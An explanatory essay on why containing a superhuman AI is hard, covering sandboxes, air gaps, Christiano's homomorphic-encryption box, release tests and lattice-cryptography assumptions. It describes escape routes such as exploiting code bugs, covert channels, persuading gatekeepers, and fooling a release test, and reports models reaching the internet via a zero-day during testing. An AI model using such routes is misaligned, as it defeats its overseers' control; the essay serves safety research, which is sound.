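# Why boxing a superhuman AI is hard: homomorphic encryption, code bugs and the attack surface of containment

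## What it means to box an AI

AI boxing, or AI containment, means running an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators have chosen. A box can range from a software setting that keeps a program out of certain folders to a sealed computer in a guarded building with no network connection. Developers box AI systems every day, mostly to prevent accidents. Containing a system far more capable than the people who built it is harder, and people have argued about it for more than twenty years.

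The main objection to boxing comes from computer security. Human-written code contains mistakes, some of which let a program do what its owner has forbidden, and a superhuman AI should be better than any human at finding them. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, describes boxed systems with apparent skepticism as "allegedly safer due to allegedly having extremely restricted manipulable channels" to the outside.

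Boxing restricts an AI without changing its goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted proposals for controlling a very capable AI into two classes, which *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) sets out in a table. The first, capability control, limits what the AI can do. It includes boxing, running the AI on inferior hardware, and fitting tripwires that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. The second, motivation selection, changes the AI's goals so that it would do no harm even if nothing held it back.

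A box also differs from an off switch, which works only if somebody notices the trouble in time and everything that matters is still on the machine being switched off. A system that has copied itself to a second computer survives the loss of the first. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes containment as the problem of making the off switch work. The container has to keep the AI from tampering with its surroundings and keep the researchers' observations of it accurate, since they can hardly know to switch off an AI that has altered the records they rely on.

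### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists were working on a version of this problem long before anyone had an AI that needed confining. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who runs a program that belongs to someone else, such as a tax calculator. The customer has to enter private figures to get an answer, and wants to be sure that the calculator does not pass them to the company that wrote it. A leak will usually leave no sign that anything happened, whereas a mistake in the sums at least leaves the customer with the wrong answer as evidence.

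Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as writing the data to a file that the service's owner can open later. Less obviously, the service could encode a few bits in the bill it sends, or signal through the locks that stop two programs from using one file at once. It could also make the whole computer run slightly slower and faster while another program measures the speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert, meaning that nobody intended it to carry information.

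Forbidding a confined program to call any other program is enough to stop every leak. Lampson judged this total isolation "quite impractical", because even harmless-looking requests to the supervisor can leak information. The supervisor, today's operating system, allocates files, memory and processor time. It cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and to be trustworthy it has to block every channel. Lampson argued that this was possible but conceded that "there is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a covert channel is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and cap its rate.

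In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy applies Lampson's rules to AI largely unchanged. But a capable AI is very different from the tax calculator, a fixed piece of code whose owner has to plan any leak beforehand and wait outside to collect the data. The AI can look for a way out while it runs, without an accomplice, by trying something, observing the result and trying something else. It can also do damage without sending data to anyone, for instance by deleting files or taking over another computer. Containing an AI therefore involves more than secrecy, which was Lampson's only concern.

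Some engineers already design boxes to contain a hostile AI. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a box for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on a developer's own computer. Its design "treats the agent itself as the adversary", whether hidden instructions in a web page may have hijacked the agent or the agent may simply have made a dangerous mistake. Ignoring the cause seems right, because engineers don't have to settle whether an AI has intentions of its own before building a box that would hold if it did.

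### What a box consists of

The innermost part is usually a software barrier, or sandbox. In systems security, as Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, explain, the word means an environment that restricts an untrusted program's permissions and its access to resources. (AI researchers also apply it to simulators and supervised trials, which can cause confusion.) Prasakis sorts sandboxes by where the barrier sits:

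- Some share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, and have it refuse most of the program's requests.
- Some rely on the environment in which a particular programming language runs.
- Virtual machines give the confined program a kernel of its own, so that it would have to break through the virtual machine's software before it reached the host.

Network rules around the sandbox limit which other machines the program may contact. The hardware underneath includes the graphics chips that do most of AI's arithmetic and whose control software needs deep access to the machine. Operators can also secure the room by cutting every network connection, which engineers call an air gap, and by shielding the walls, because a running computer gives off faint radio signals. The box also includes the staff, who set the rules and read the output. Babcock and colleagues point out that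 developers may create unintended connections across an air gap just to get round a technical problem, and people have long debated whether an AI could persuade its human gatekeeper to open the box.

Singh and colleagues add monitors, a way to intervene, and a written account of the residual risk, meaning whatever crosses the boundary despite the controls. Everyday practice falls well short of this. In Prasakis's survey of 68 people who use coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited largely through personal and university networks and treats the figure as anecdotal.

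A web browser is a familiar example of how such an arrangement can fail. Each tab runs code from a website that the user has no particular reason to trust, inside a sandbox that should keep the code away from the user's files. The **attack surface** is every point at which that code could influence something beyond the tab, such as the component that draws pictures, the one that plays sound, or the pop-up that asks for permission to use the camera. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. With a boxed AI, the possible attacker starts inside that boundary, rather than outside it as most people picture.

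The **trusted base** is everything that must work correctly for the sandbox to hold. For the browser tab, that means the browser, the operating system, the processor, and the user who clicks "allow" or "block". NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* covers hardware, software and firmware (the software built into devices). For an AI box, the list must also include people, since a careless or dishonest operator can defeat the other safeguards. A box with a small attack surface, such as one narrow opening, can still have an enormous trusted base if millions of lines of code behind that opening all have to be correct.

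An **exploitable bug** is a fault in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner has forbidden. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, are not exploitable. But if a browser mishandles certain damaged images in a way that lets a website read the user's files, that bug is exploitable. It is also a **zero-day** until the browser's maker has learned of it and fixed it. Official definitions differ slightly. NIST's *zero day attack* requires a previously unknown flaw, whereas *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, includes flaws that have no fix yet. The broader sense suits the discussion of boxes better, because a system can escape through a known flaw that has not been fixed as well as through an unknown one.

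### Containment as a tool for testing

Babcock and colleagues studied how to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI) during early testing, not permanently. An AGI is a system about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. Researchers learn what such a system can do, and what it aims at, mainly by testing it. But if the system can find new security flaws, the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

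Their example is an AI trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario. Human players have found bugs in the game that let them run their own code inside it. The AI would treat such bugs as an ordinary part of its world and use them if they raised its score. Without being malicious or even wanting to escape, it could then use a second bug, in the software that imitates the game console, to reach the host computer, where still higher scores might be available.

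From this they derive six requirements. A container should:

1. prevent unintended input and output;
2. protect logs and debugging information from the AI;
3. support reliable automatic checks that can halt it;
4. make every run reproducible;
5. allow the hardware to return to a pristine state afterwards;
6. keep simultaneous tests from communicating.

An air gap helps with the first of these but does very little for the rest. As of 2016, they knew of no available software that met all six.

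They also grade containment by how much it burdens the developers. Most of the examples below come from *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), a follow-up by the same three people, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy.

| Level | Cost to the developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, comparable to adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, ordinary sandboxes |
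| Medium | Noticeable loss of performance or convenience | Specialized hardware, independent supervision in real time, wiping what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of speed, convenience or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers as the only output, a data center in a very inaccessible place, running the AI in encrypted form |

Christiano proposed the encrypted version in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). By 2017 the three had tightened their definition of "heavy" to require strong theoretical reason to believe that nothing could get around the measure. They assumed that a superintelligence can use any weakness that exists. They doubted that developers in a competitive race would adopt such measures, and expected responsible ones to stop at medium.

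For the levels that developers might really adopt, they recommended defense in depth, which means placing several different barriers one behind another, with alarms that let the staff shut the system down after a first failed attempt. They wanted layers because every major sandbox and virtual machine product they looked up had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any of these products could hold a smarter-than-human system, and they wrote that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". Its purpose was to give researchers time to build an AI with better properties, such as value learning and corrigibility, which together would make a box unnecessary. An AI with value learning works out what people value and furthers it. A corrigible AI helps its makers correct its faults, or at least does not resist them.

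Their 2016 view that significant time probably remained before containment would matter has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in a test environment without direct internet access had reached the internet through a zero-day vulnerability. Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

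### The case against boxing

It is easy to build a box that nothing gets out of. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known critics of boxing, suggest burying the computers in a dozen meters of concrete and never letting anyone near them. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they call such an AI safe but useless, since its builders wanted cures and inventions from it and those have to leave the box somehow. The argument that matters is therefore about boxes people can use. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

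1. Every usable box rests on code, hardware and people.
2. The code, the hardware and the people's procedures contain exploitable faults that their makers do not know about.
3. A capable enough system will find one of these faults, and use it, before the defenders repair it.
4. A single success may be irreversible.

If all four hold, a box alone cannot protect the world from a superhuman AI that would do harm if it got out. The first two mean that a way out exists. The third is about a race in which the system has the advantage, because the defenders have to close every hole that matters, while the system needs only one, or one in each layer if the layers are truly independent. The fourth is why ordinary security practice, in which companies get breached, patch the hole and carry on, may be a poor guide. Babcock and colleagues also warned in 2017 that many of the scenarios people foresee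 allow no second chance.

Each premise is open to dispute. Encryption might reduce how much code and how many people a box has to depend on. Mathematical proofs about programs might rule out whole classes of fault. Whether flaws can be found faster than they are repaired is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a system slightly better than human experts and one vastly better. "May be irreversible" covers a wide range of probabilities, and OpenAI did deactivate the research prototype involved in its July incident.

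A more modest position is compatible with all four premises. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, grants that a box is a poor main defense but still wants one as an additional measure, because effective confinement would stop some dangerous AIs. Yampolskiy thinks long-term confinement is unlikely to succeed but hopes it would give researchers a little more time.

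## How homomorphic encryption would hold an AI

An ordinary sandbox runs the AI's instructions directly on a computer and blocks the dangerous ones. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the computer would instead carry out the AI's whole computation on encrypted data, and nobody without the secret key could tell what the AI was working out. Cryptographers wanted FHE for privacy, so that a hospital could have a cloud company process its patients' records without letting the company read them. Used to box an AI, the same encryption would protect the company running the computer from the AI.

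### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Public-key encryption uses two keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can unscramble the result, which is called a ciphertext. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* compares the public key to an open padlock that its owner hands out, which anyone can snap shut on a box but only the owner can unlock.

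With most encryption, someone who alters a ciphertext without the key gets garbage. Homomorphic encryption lets them alter it in a meaningful way. Besides a procedure for encrypting (Enc) and one for decrypting (Dec), it has a third, Eval, which applies a function f to data that is still encrypted. The three fit together like this:

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

You encrypt x, have somebody run a program called the evaluator to apply f to the ciphertext, and decrypt the result to get f(x). The evaluator needs only the public key, so whoever runs it learns neither x nor f(x). The encryption is fully homomorphic if f can be any function.

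Eval could satisfy the equation trivially by attaching a description of f to the untouched ciphertext and leaving the key holder to decrypt x and apply f. Gentry rules this out by requiring that the output of Eval be no larger, and no slower to decrypt, than a fresh ciphertext. The trivial scheme would be pointless for a cloud customer, who would end up doing all the work, but dangerous for an AI box, because decrypting the result would mean running the AI unencrypted.

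The standard of secrecy is called semantic security. An attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to guess which it is. Guessing blindly succeeds half the time, and the encryption is semantically secure if no attacker with feasible computing time can do noticeably better. The encryption must therefore be randomized, because if every message had only one ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which one matched.

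Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that fully homomorphic encryption might be possible, but could not find a secure scheme. Craig Gentry found the first one in 2009. That year, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey* that Gentry's scheme "might or might not turn out to be" the biggest cryptographic breakthrough in decades.

### A version small enough to do by hand

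Gentry's first construction used the geometry of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A year later, van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, published one that needs only whole numbers. It encrypts one bit at a time. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, you pick random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and compute

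c = pq + 2r + m

To decrypt, you divide c by p and look at the remainder, which is 2r + m. Since 2r is even, the remainder is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

Suppose the secret is p = 101. To encrypt a 1, take q = 7 and r = 2, which gives 707 + 4 + 1 = 712. To encrypt a 0, take q = 5 and r = 3, which gives 505 + 6 + 0 = 511. Someone who has never seen the number 101 can now add and multiply these ciphertexts:

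| Ciphertext | Value | Accumulated noise | Remainder for p = 101 | Decrypts to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted 1 | 712 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Encrypted 0 | 511 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 712 + 511 | 1,223 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 712 × 511 | 363,832 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 363,832 × 712 | 259,048,384 | 150 | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The noise is the small amount by which a ciphertext differs from a multiple of the secret number p. If two ciphertexts are pq₁ + n₁ and pq₂ + n₂, with noises n₁ and n₂, their sum is a multiple of p plus n₁ + n₂, and their product is a multiple of p plus n₁ × n₂. Decryption removes the multiple of p and keeps only whether the rest is odd or even. The sum of the noises is odd when exactly one of the two encrypted bits is 1, and the product is odd only when both are 1.

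Those two operations are enough to build any computation. NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), so addition, subtraction and multiplication can build every logic gate in a computer chip. Gentry notes that a program that runs for a given number of steps becomes a circuit with that many gates, give or take a modest factor.

The last row of the table shows decryption failing. Multiplying by 712 once more raises the noise from 30 to 150. Van Dijk and colleagues measure the remainder from the nearest multiple of p, above or below, so decryption is reliable only while the noise stays under p/2, which here is 50.5. The nearest multiple to 150 is 101, and subtracting that odd number from an even one leaves 49, which is odd. The key holder therefore reads a 1, although 0 AND 1 is 0. The evaluator gets no warning of the error because it doesn't know p.

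It would be nice to leave the noise out, but the noise is what hides the secret. Without it, the two ciphertexts would be 707 and 505, and the method for finding greatest common divisors that Euclid described more than two thousand years ago would give their common factor, 101, in a couple of steps. The same method applied to 712 and 511 gives 1. As far as anyone knew when the scheme appeared, recovering a large p from many near-multiples of it took an impractical amount of time. (With a secret as small as 101, an attacker could of course just try every number.)

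So far, encrypting a bit requires the secret p, so this is a secret-key scheme. The owner can easily turn it into a public-key scheme by publishing a list of encryptions of zero. Anyone who wants to encrypt a bit then adds it to a random selection from the list. With 206 and 305 on the list, for example, a 1 could become 1 + 206 + 305 = 512. That is 5 × 101 + 7, and because the remainder 7 is odd, it decrypts to 1.

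### Noise and bootstrapping

Making the numbers bigger helps, but only up to a point. With the sizes Gentry suggests, the noise in a fresh ciphertext is λ bits long and the secret is λ² bits long, where λ sets the level of security. With λ = 100, the noise starts at 100 bits and has to stay below about 10,000. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the lengths of their noises, so squaring a ciphertext doubles the length. Six successive squarings bring it to 6,400 bits, and a seventh pushes it past the limit and ruins the result. Six are enough for a simple keyword search but far too few for an AI, whose computation has an enormous number of steps that depend on earlier ones.

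Gentry's remedy, bootstrapping, relies on the fact that decryption gets rid of noise. The evaluator must not decrypt anything. But decryption is a function like any other, so the evaluator can apply it under encryption:

1. The owner creates two key pairs, encrypts the first secret key with the second public key, and gives the result to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator computes with ciphertexts under the first key until they have become almost too noisy.
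3. It encrypts each noisy ciphertext again, with the second public key. The underlying bit now sits inside two layers.
4. It applies the decryption procedure to the encrypted first key and the doubly encrypted bit. This strips off the inner layer while the outer one stays in place.

The result is the same bit encrypted under the second key. The old noise is gone, and the only remaining noise comes from step 4. If there is less of it than before, the evaluator can do more computation before it has to refresh the ciphertext again with a third key.

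Gentry explains this with a jeweler, Alice, who doesn't trust her workers. She has them assemble rings inside a locked glovebox whose gloves stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the whole box inside a second one, which already holds the key to the first, and uses the second box's gloves to unlock the first and keep working. The worker can never touch the gold with bare hands. This works only if unlocking a box takes less than a minute, so that some time is left to work on the ring.

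The whole-number scheme narrowly fails that test in its basic form. Decrypting involves multiplying the ciphertext by 1/p, and multiplying two such long numbers takes more successive operations than the noise allows. The fix is to publish a hint about 1/p, so that whoever makes a ciphertext can do most of the computation before decryption. The hint is a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to roughly 1/p, and only the key holder knows which ones. This adds a second unproved assumption, that finding those few numbers without the key is hard.

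A long computation would also need a long chain of keys. The owner can avoid this by encrypting the secret key under its own public key and using that one pair throughout. For most schemes, Gentry knew of no attack that this made possible, but proving it safe is usually difficult. An operator who did not want to rely on its safety could keep the chain, but would have to decide in advance how long the AI will run.

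### Christiano's scheme

A program is also data, a string of bits that another program, called an interpreter, reads and carries out. If f is the interpreter and x is the AI's code together with everything the AI should know, an evaluator that computes f on encrypted x runs the AI and learns only the length of its code.

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano proposed using homomorphic encryption to box an AI. In his scenario, someone has designed a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal could probably solve very hard problems, but nobody can show that it is safe. The operators want Hal to design a friendly AI, meaning one that reliably acts in people's interests, and they have a program that can automatically check whether a design qualifies.

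The obvious plan is to run Hal with no screen and no network, and let the checking program read the result. Christiano was not satisfied with that. Any computation gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. The encrypted version goes as follows:

1. The operators generate a key pair and encrypt Hal's code, along with the information about the world that Hal needs. They keep the secret key well away from the computer that will run Hal.
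2. The evaluator runs Hal for a set time, using only the public key. Hal can write to an output, which is encrypted like everything else.
3. The operators destroy Hal and keep the encrypted output.
4. The evaluator applies the release test to that output, still under encryption. The test asks whether the output is the code of a certifiably friendly AI, and the answer is one encrypted bit.
5. The operators decrypt that bit. If it is a no, they decrypt nothing else.
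6. If it is a yes, the evaluator runs the new AI, also under encryption, and the operators decrypt only the message that the new AI produces.

No one reads anything Hal wrote, and even the new AI's code stays encrypted. By the time anyone knows the verdict, Hal no longer exists, so it can't react to a refusal or try again. Hal's direct influence on the operators is limited to a single yes or no, unless the test passes something it shouldn't.

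This scenario assumes that Hal is a finished design that nobody has run. Today's AI systems don't fit this assumption well, because training a neural network means running it repeatedly while adjusting it. A developer who encrypted a dangerous model only after training it would have left it unboxed for months. *FHE can't save us* (2024) therefore describes a version that also encrypts the training and the safety evaluation. The developers decrypt the model only if it passes the evaluation. Otherwise, they delete it and learn only that it failed. This keeps the model boxed during training, but a model that passes is released whole, whereas Christiano's scheme releases a message.

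### Why an encrypted AI could not reach outside

Christiano argues for security by reduction, the usual form of proof in cryptography. A reduction shows that anyone who could do one thing could also do something else that people have good reason to think is infeasible. Here, if the running AI could detectably affect the outside world, someone could use that effect to break the encryption.

In the guessing game that defines semantic security, the two messages can be Hal's code and a harmless program of the same length, such as one that counts upwards and ignores its input. Someone flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker has only the public key, but that is enough to run the ciphertext on an evaluator and watch what happens. If the suspected effect appears, the attacker guesses Hal, and otherwise guesses the harmless program.

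Say the effect appears with probability a when Hal is running and with probability b when the harmless program is. The attacker then guesses correctly with probability

½ + (a − b)/2

If Hal managed to affect the outside world in one run out of a thousand, and the harmless program never did, the attacker would guess correctly 50.05% of the time. Even this small advantage would break semantic security, which allows only an advantage that shrinks faster than any inverse power of the key length as the key grows. So if the encryption is secure, Hal and the harmless program must cause any feasibly detectable effect at almost exactly the same rate. A catastrophe is easy to detect, so Hal can't cause one more than negligibly more often than a program that just counts.

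The argument is much stronger than an ordinary security review because it doesn't depend on how the effect comes about. Nobody has to list every channel, which Lampson doubted anyone could do. The evaluator's heat, radio emissions and power load all depend on the ciphertexts, which look the same whichever program is inside. An escape through an unknown physical effect would also be a way of telling the two programs apart.

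The guarantee holds only if the encryption is as hard to break as cryptographers believe. The world outside must also not contain the secret key in any form that could leak to the evaluator, which is why Christiano asks for the AI to be "sufficiently isolated" from it. The guarantee ends when the operators use the secret key on something that Hal has influenced, and after that they depend on the release test.

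### The evaluator's attack surface

In an ordinary sandbox, the AI chooses which parts of the surrounding software to call and what input to give them. If a rarely used operating system function has a bug, the AI can look for it by sending unusual data and learning from the error messages. A homomorphic evaluator performs the same list of additions and multiplications whatever the AI is thinking, so the AI can't probe it this way. The numbers the evaluator handles also depend on randomness that the AI never sees, so the AI can't make a particular pattern of bits appear in the computer's memory.

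The requirement that the computation run the same way whatever the encrypted data contains is rather demanding. Gentry points out that an evaluator can't skip most of a sorted list, as a normal search does, because leaving half of the ciphertexts untouched would reveal that they were irrelevant. It can't stop early either. As Kun (2024) explains, an FHE program has to run as many instructions as the worst input would need, since finishing sooner would show that the input was an easier one. Even the length of the output has to be fixed beforehand, and the evaluator truncates or pads the result to fit. An operator therefore has to decide in advance how long Hal will think, how much memory it gets and how much it may write. Neural networks suit this better than most software, because they do much the same arithmetic whatever their input.

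The secrecy holds even if the evaluator is badly written. Semantic security has to hold against every feasible program an attacker might run on the ciphertexts, and an evaluator full of bugs is one of those programs. Van Dijk and colleagues make the underlying point that Eval is a public algorithm with no secrets. So the operating system, the graphics chips and their control software, which together may run to many millions of lines of code, no longer have to be flawless to keep the AI in. This seems to be the idea's biggest advantage, because the case against boxing relies heavily on bugs in that kind of code.

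The same components must still be correct for the answer to be right. A faulty evaluator could turn an encrypted "no" into an encrypted "yes" while applying the release test, and FHE alone would not reveal the mistake.

A commenter on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption* doubted that leaks through heat or timing would be an important part of the problem. The commenter expected companies to deploy AI widely enough to cause plenty of trouble well before an AI used in an extremely limited way could transform anything. This argument about where to spend effort could be right even if the encrypted box worked perfectly.

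### What the operators still have to trust

The parts that must work are the ones that handle the secret key, plus the release test.

The first step is to generate the key. It has to come from real randomness, because an attacker who can predict the random numbers can rebuild the key. This step can happen before the AI has ever run, on a small separate machine that takes no input from it, so the AI can't interfere, though it could later benefit from a mistake made in this step.

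Encryption also needs fresh random numbers for every ciphertext, and these have to stay secret along with the key. A proof about the mathematics doesn't cover the machine that does the encrypting. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023) gives an example from the Second World War. The US Army and Navy used a Bell Telephone machine, the 131-B2, to encrypt messages with a one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. The pad has perfect secrecy, meaning that even unlimited computing power can't recover the message from the ciphertext. But in 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by chance that an oscilloscope across the room jumped whenever the machine was working, and the jumps revealed the original message.

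Terrisse adds that this leak arose during encryption, whereas an AI in an encrypted box would be active during evaluation. That distinction is fair, and it supports doing the encryption elsewhere, before the run. Terrisse still sees a probability of around 95% that a superintelligence would find a flaw in such a box, even if thousands of cryptographers had agreed that it was sound. The figure is a personal guess, though Terrisse was trying to build such a box.

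Decryption uses the key on the AI's work. Christiano worried that computations involving the key would leak some of it as radiation, and that a powerful enough AI might reconstruct the key from detailed sensor data. The proposed remedies were to do those computations on a quantum computer, or to "shred" the key so that nobody could recover it by eavesdropping. Shredding would require another cryptographic tool to reveal the final message, and Christiano left that tool to be developed.

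Anyone who holds the whole key can decrypt anything, including Hal's raw output, and might do so out of curiosity or ambition, or under threat. *FHE can't save us* suggests splitting the key among several institutions or countries so that, for example, five out of seven must cooperate to decrypt. This protects against one reckless key holder, but it doesn't help if all seven trust a release test that is wrong.

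The release test is the only human-written program left that has to judge material the AI chooses. It runs under encryption, so a bug in it can't give the AI control of the host computer. But a bug can make it return a "yes" for something it should reject, and an intelligent system that knows or can guess how the test works will look for such a case. One false "yes" is enough for step 6 of Christiano's scheme to deliver a message from an AI that Hal designed. *FHE can't save us* openly assumes a reliable test too, since its version comes close to mathematical certainty only if the evaluation can judge alignment correctly.

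### Certifying an AI that a hostile system built

In a 2010 comment on Christiano's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned the scheme's test for friendliness, not its cryptography. He argued that the scheme is useful only if, at the same time, people can build a hostile superintelligence, can prove that a mind it built is friendly, and can't yet build a friendly AI directly. He thought it very unlikely that such a time would ever come.

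The proof techniques Yudkowsky had in mind were meant "to preserve the Friendly intent of the programmers". They would start from a fairly simple AI and ensure that it kept its purpose while it rewrote itself perhaps a billion times. They could not find friendliness in a finished mind whose maker never intended it to be friendly, and Yudkowsky expected that to take considerably stronger techniques.

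Christiano disagreed about the order of events and thought it very unlikely that people would learn to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one. He also replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it, and a simple program can do the checking. Hal would have to deliver the new AI with a proof that it was friendly, and the release test would only check the proof line by line. People would need a formal language in which they could state what friendliness means. Christiano admitted that this might be as hard as the original problem.

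Another commenter asked whether you would trust your proof system enough to act on a proof from a hostile superintelligence. This concern applies even more to the definition of friendliness than to the rules of logic. A human mathematician who works from a slightly wrong definition will probably build something close to what everybody meant, but a hostile system would search for the design that satisfies the definition and does the most damage.

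Part of Yudkowsky's objection has an answer. The test can be useful even if it rejects everything except designs of one special form, so it needn't be able to judge every possible program. If Yudkowsky's own theory worked, for instance, the test could require an AI to descend from a known friendly program through a series of changes, each with a proof that it preserved friendliness. It would then not matter that a hostile system had found the series. But someone would have to supply the initial friendly program, and anyone who had one would already be well on the way to building a friendly AI themselves, so Hal would only save them time.

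Another commenter argued that an AI might influence its keepers without any output. It could create extraordinary people inside its own mind, and the keepers, suspecting that these people existed, might feel obliged to let them live. Christiano answered with the line that people tend to remember from this discussion, "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine", and said that a quarantine with a proof behind it would work unless its computational assumptions were false. As for the moral pressure, Christiano thought that running the AI this way was no worse than having its code lying around.

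In a note added to the post, Christiano agreed that certifying friendliness was "probably incredibly difficult", though likely easier than creating a friendly AI from scratch, and said that the quarantine could be useful without that certification. His follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), compared the AI to a brilliant genie that hates humanity and can speak only through a filter you choose. The filter might, for example, accept only answers that a program can verify, to problems that have exactly one correct answer. The genie can refuse to answer, but it can't choose between several answers to suit itself. Such tests are much easier to write than a test for friendliness because they check only the answer, not the mind that produced it.

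## The mathematical assumptions behind an encrypted box

Christiano's reduction shows that an AI running under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) could detectably affect the outside world only if the encryption were breakable. The security of FHE rests on a computational assumption, an unproved belief that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. For most schemes, that problem is learning with errors (LWE) or a more compact variant of it.

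### Learning with errors

LWE is school algebra with small mistakes added. Someone picks two secret numbers, a and b, and publishes equations about them. All the arithmetic wraps around at 31, as if on a clock with 31 hours, so 30 + 2 makes 1. Suppose the secret is a = 5 and b = 8:

| Equation | Correct value | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| 3a + 7b | 9 | 10 |
| 10a + 4b | 20 | 19 |
| 6a + 11b | 25 | 25 |

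Each published value is off by −1, 0 or 1. Anyone could find a and b from the correct values by eliminating one unknown from the first two equations. Applying the same method to the published values gives a = 0 and b = 28, which is far from the right answer, because elimination multiplies the errors along with the equations.

An attacker can try guessing the errors. The errors in two equations have nine possible combinations, each giving a different candidate for the secret, and the third equation rules out all but the right one. With two unknowns, this takes a few minutes by hand. But each additional unknown requires another equation, which triples the number of combinations. With 1,000 unknowns, that number has 478 digits.

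Some attacks are much better than guessing, so cryptographers choose the size of the problem using a program that estimates how many operations each known attack would need. They usually consider a size secure if every known attack needs more than 2¹²⁸ operations, as the cryptographer Nigel Smart explains in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (2024). The estimate can't account for attacks that nobody has found yet.

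To encrypt a bit, the owner makes a fresh equation and adds 15, about half of 31, to its right-hand side if the bit is 1. Someone who knows a and b can calculate the correct value, subtract it from the right-hand side, and check whether the result is close to 0 or 15. To everyone else, the right-hand side looks like a random number. Adding two encrypted 1s gives an extra 30, which is next to 0 on this clock, so the sum decrypts to 0, as it should when bits are added without carrying. The small errors also add up, and they are the noise that bootstrapping has to remove.

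Plain LWE needs fresh random coefficients for every equation, or about a million numbers for 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. Ring-LWE, a version of LWE, needs only 1,000 because it produces each row of coefficients by shifting the previous row and changing a sign. Module-LWE lies between the two and combines several smaller blocks built like those in Ring-LWE. The popular FHE scheme BFV uses Ring-LWE, and another, TFHE, uses a variant of LWE (Cheon and Jang, 2025, *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*). The regular pattern makes encryption faster and keys smaller, but it also gives an attacker extra structure to exploit. Cryptographers call all of these lattice problems because finding the secret amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given position in a space with very many dimensions.

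### Why nobody has proved that LWE is hard

You can easily check a proposed secret by putting it into the equations and seeing whether the errors are small. Computer scientists have asked for half a century whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, a question known as P versus NP. If the answer were yes, LWE would be easy to solve. A proof that LWE is hard would therefore prove that the answer is no, and nobody has managed to prove that.

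Even that proof would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some problems have some hard cases, while encryption requires practically every randomly chosen case to be hard.

Oded Regev proved that a fast method for solving random LWE equations would also give a fast quantum method for the hardest cases of some older lattice problems. This is reassuring because many people have tried and failed to solve those problems. But the proof requires the errors to be large enough. By Smart's account, their size must exceed 2√n, where n is the number of unknowns. TFHE easily meets this condition, but BGV, a scheme closely related to BFV, does not. With about 32,000 unknowns, BGV's errors would have to exceed 362, and their typical size is about 5. The designers keep them small to allow more computation before the noise grows too large. Confidence in schemes like BGV therefore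 depends more heavily on nobody having found a good attack.

### What a superhuman mathematician changes

If the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard, no fast method for solving it exists, so even a superhuman AI could not find one. But the main evidence that it is hard is that people have looked for a fast method and failed, which is weak evidence that a far better mathematician would also fail.

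The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks there is fairly little evidence that public-key encryption is secure, even against human attackers. It needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo without a hidden shortcut. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green points out that people have found only a handful of suitable mathematical problems, and that too few researchers have studied them, especially newer families such as lattices, to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found. Green is much less worried about symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, because their designers can make them as messy as they like.

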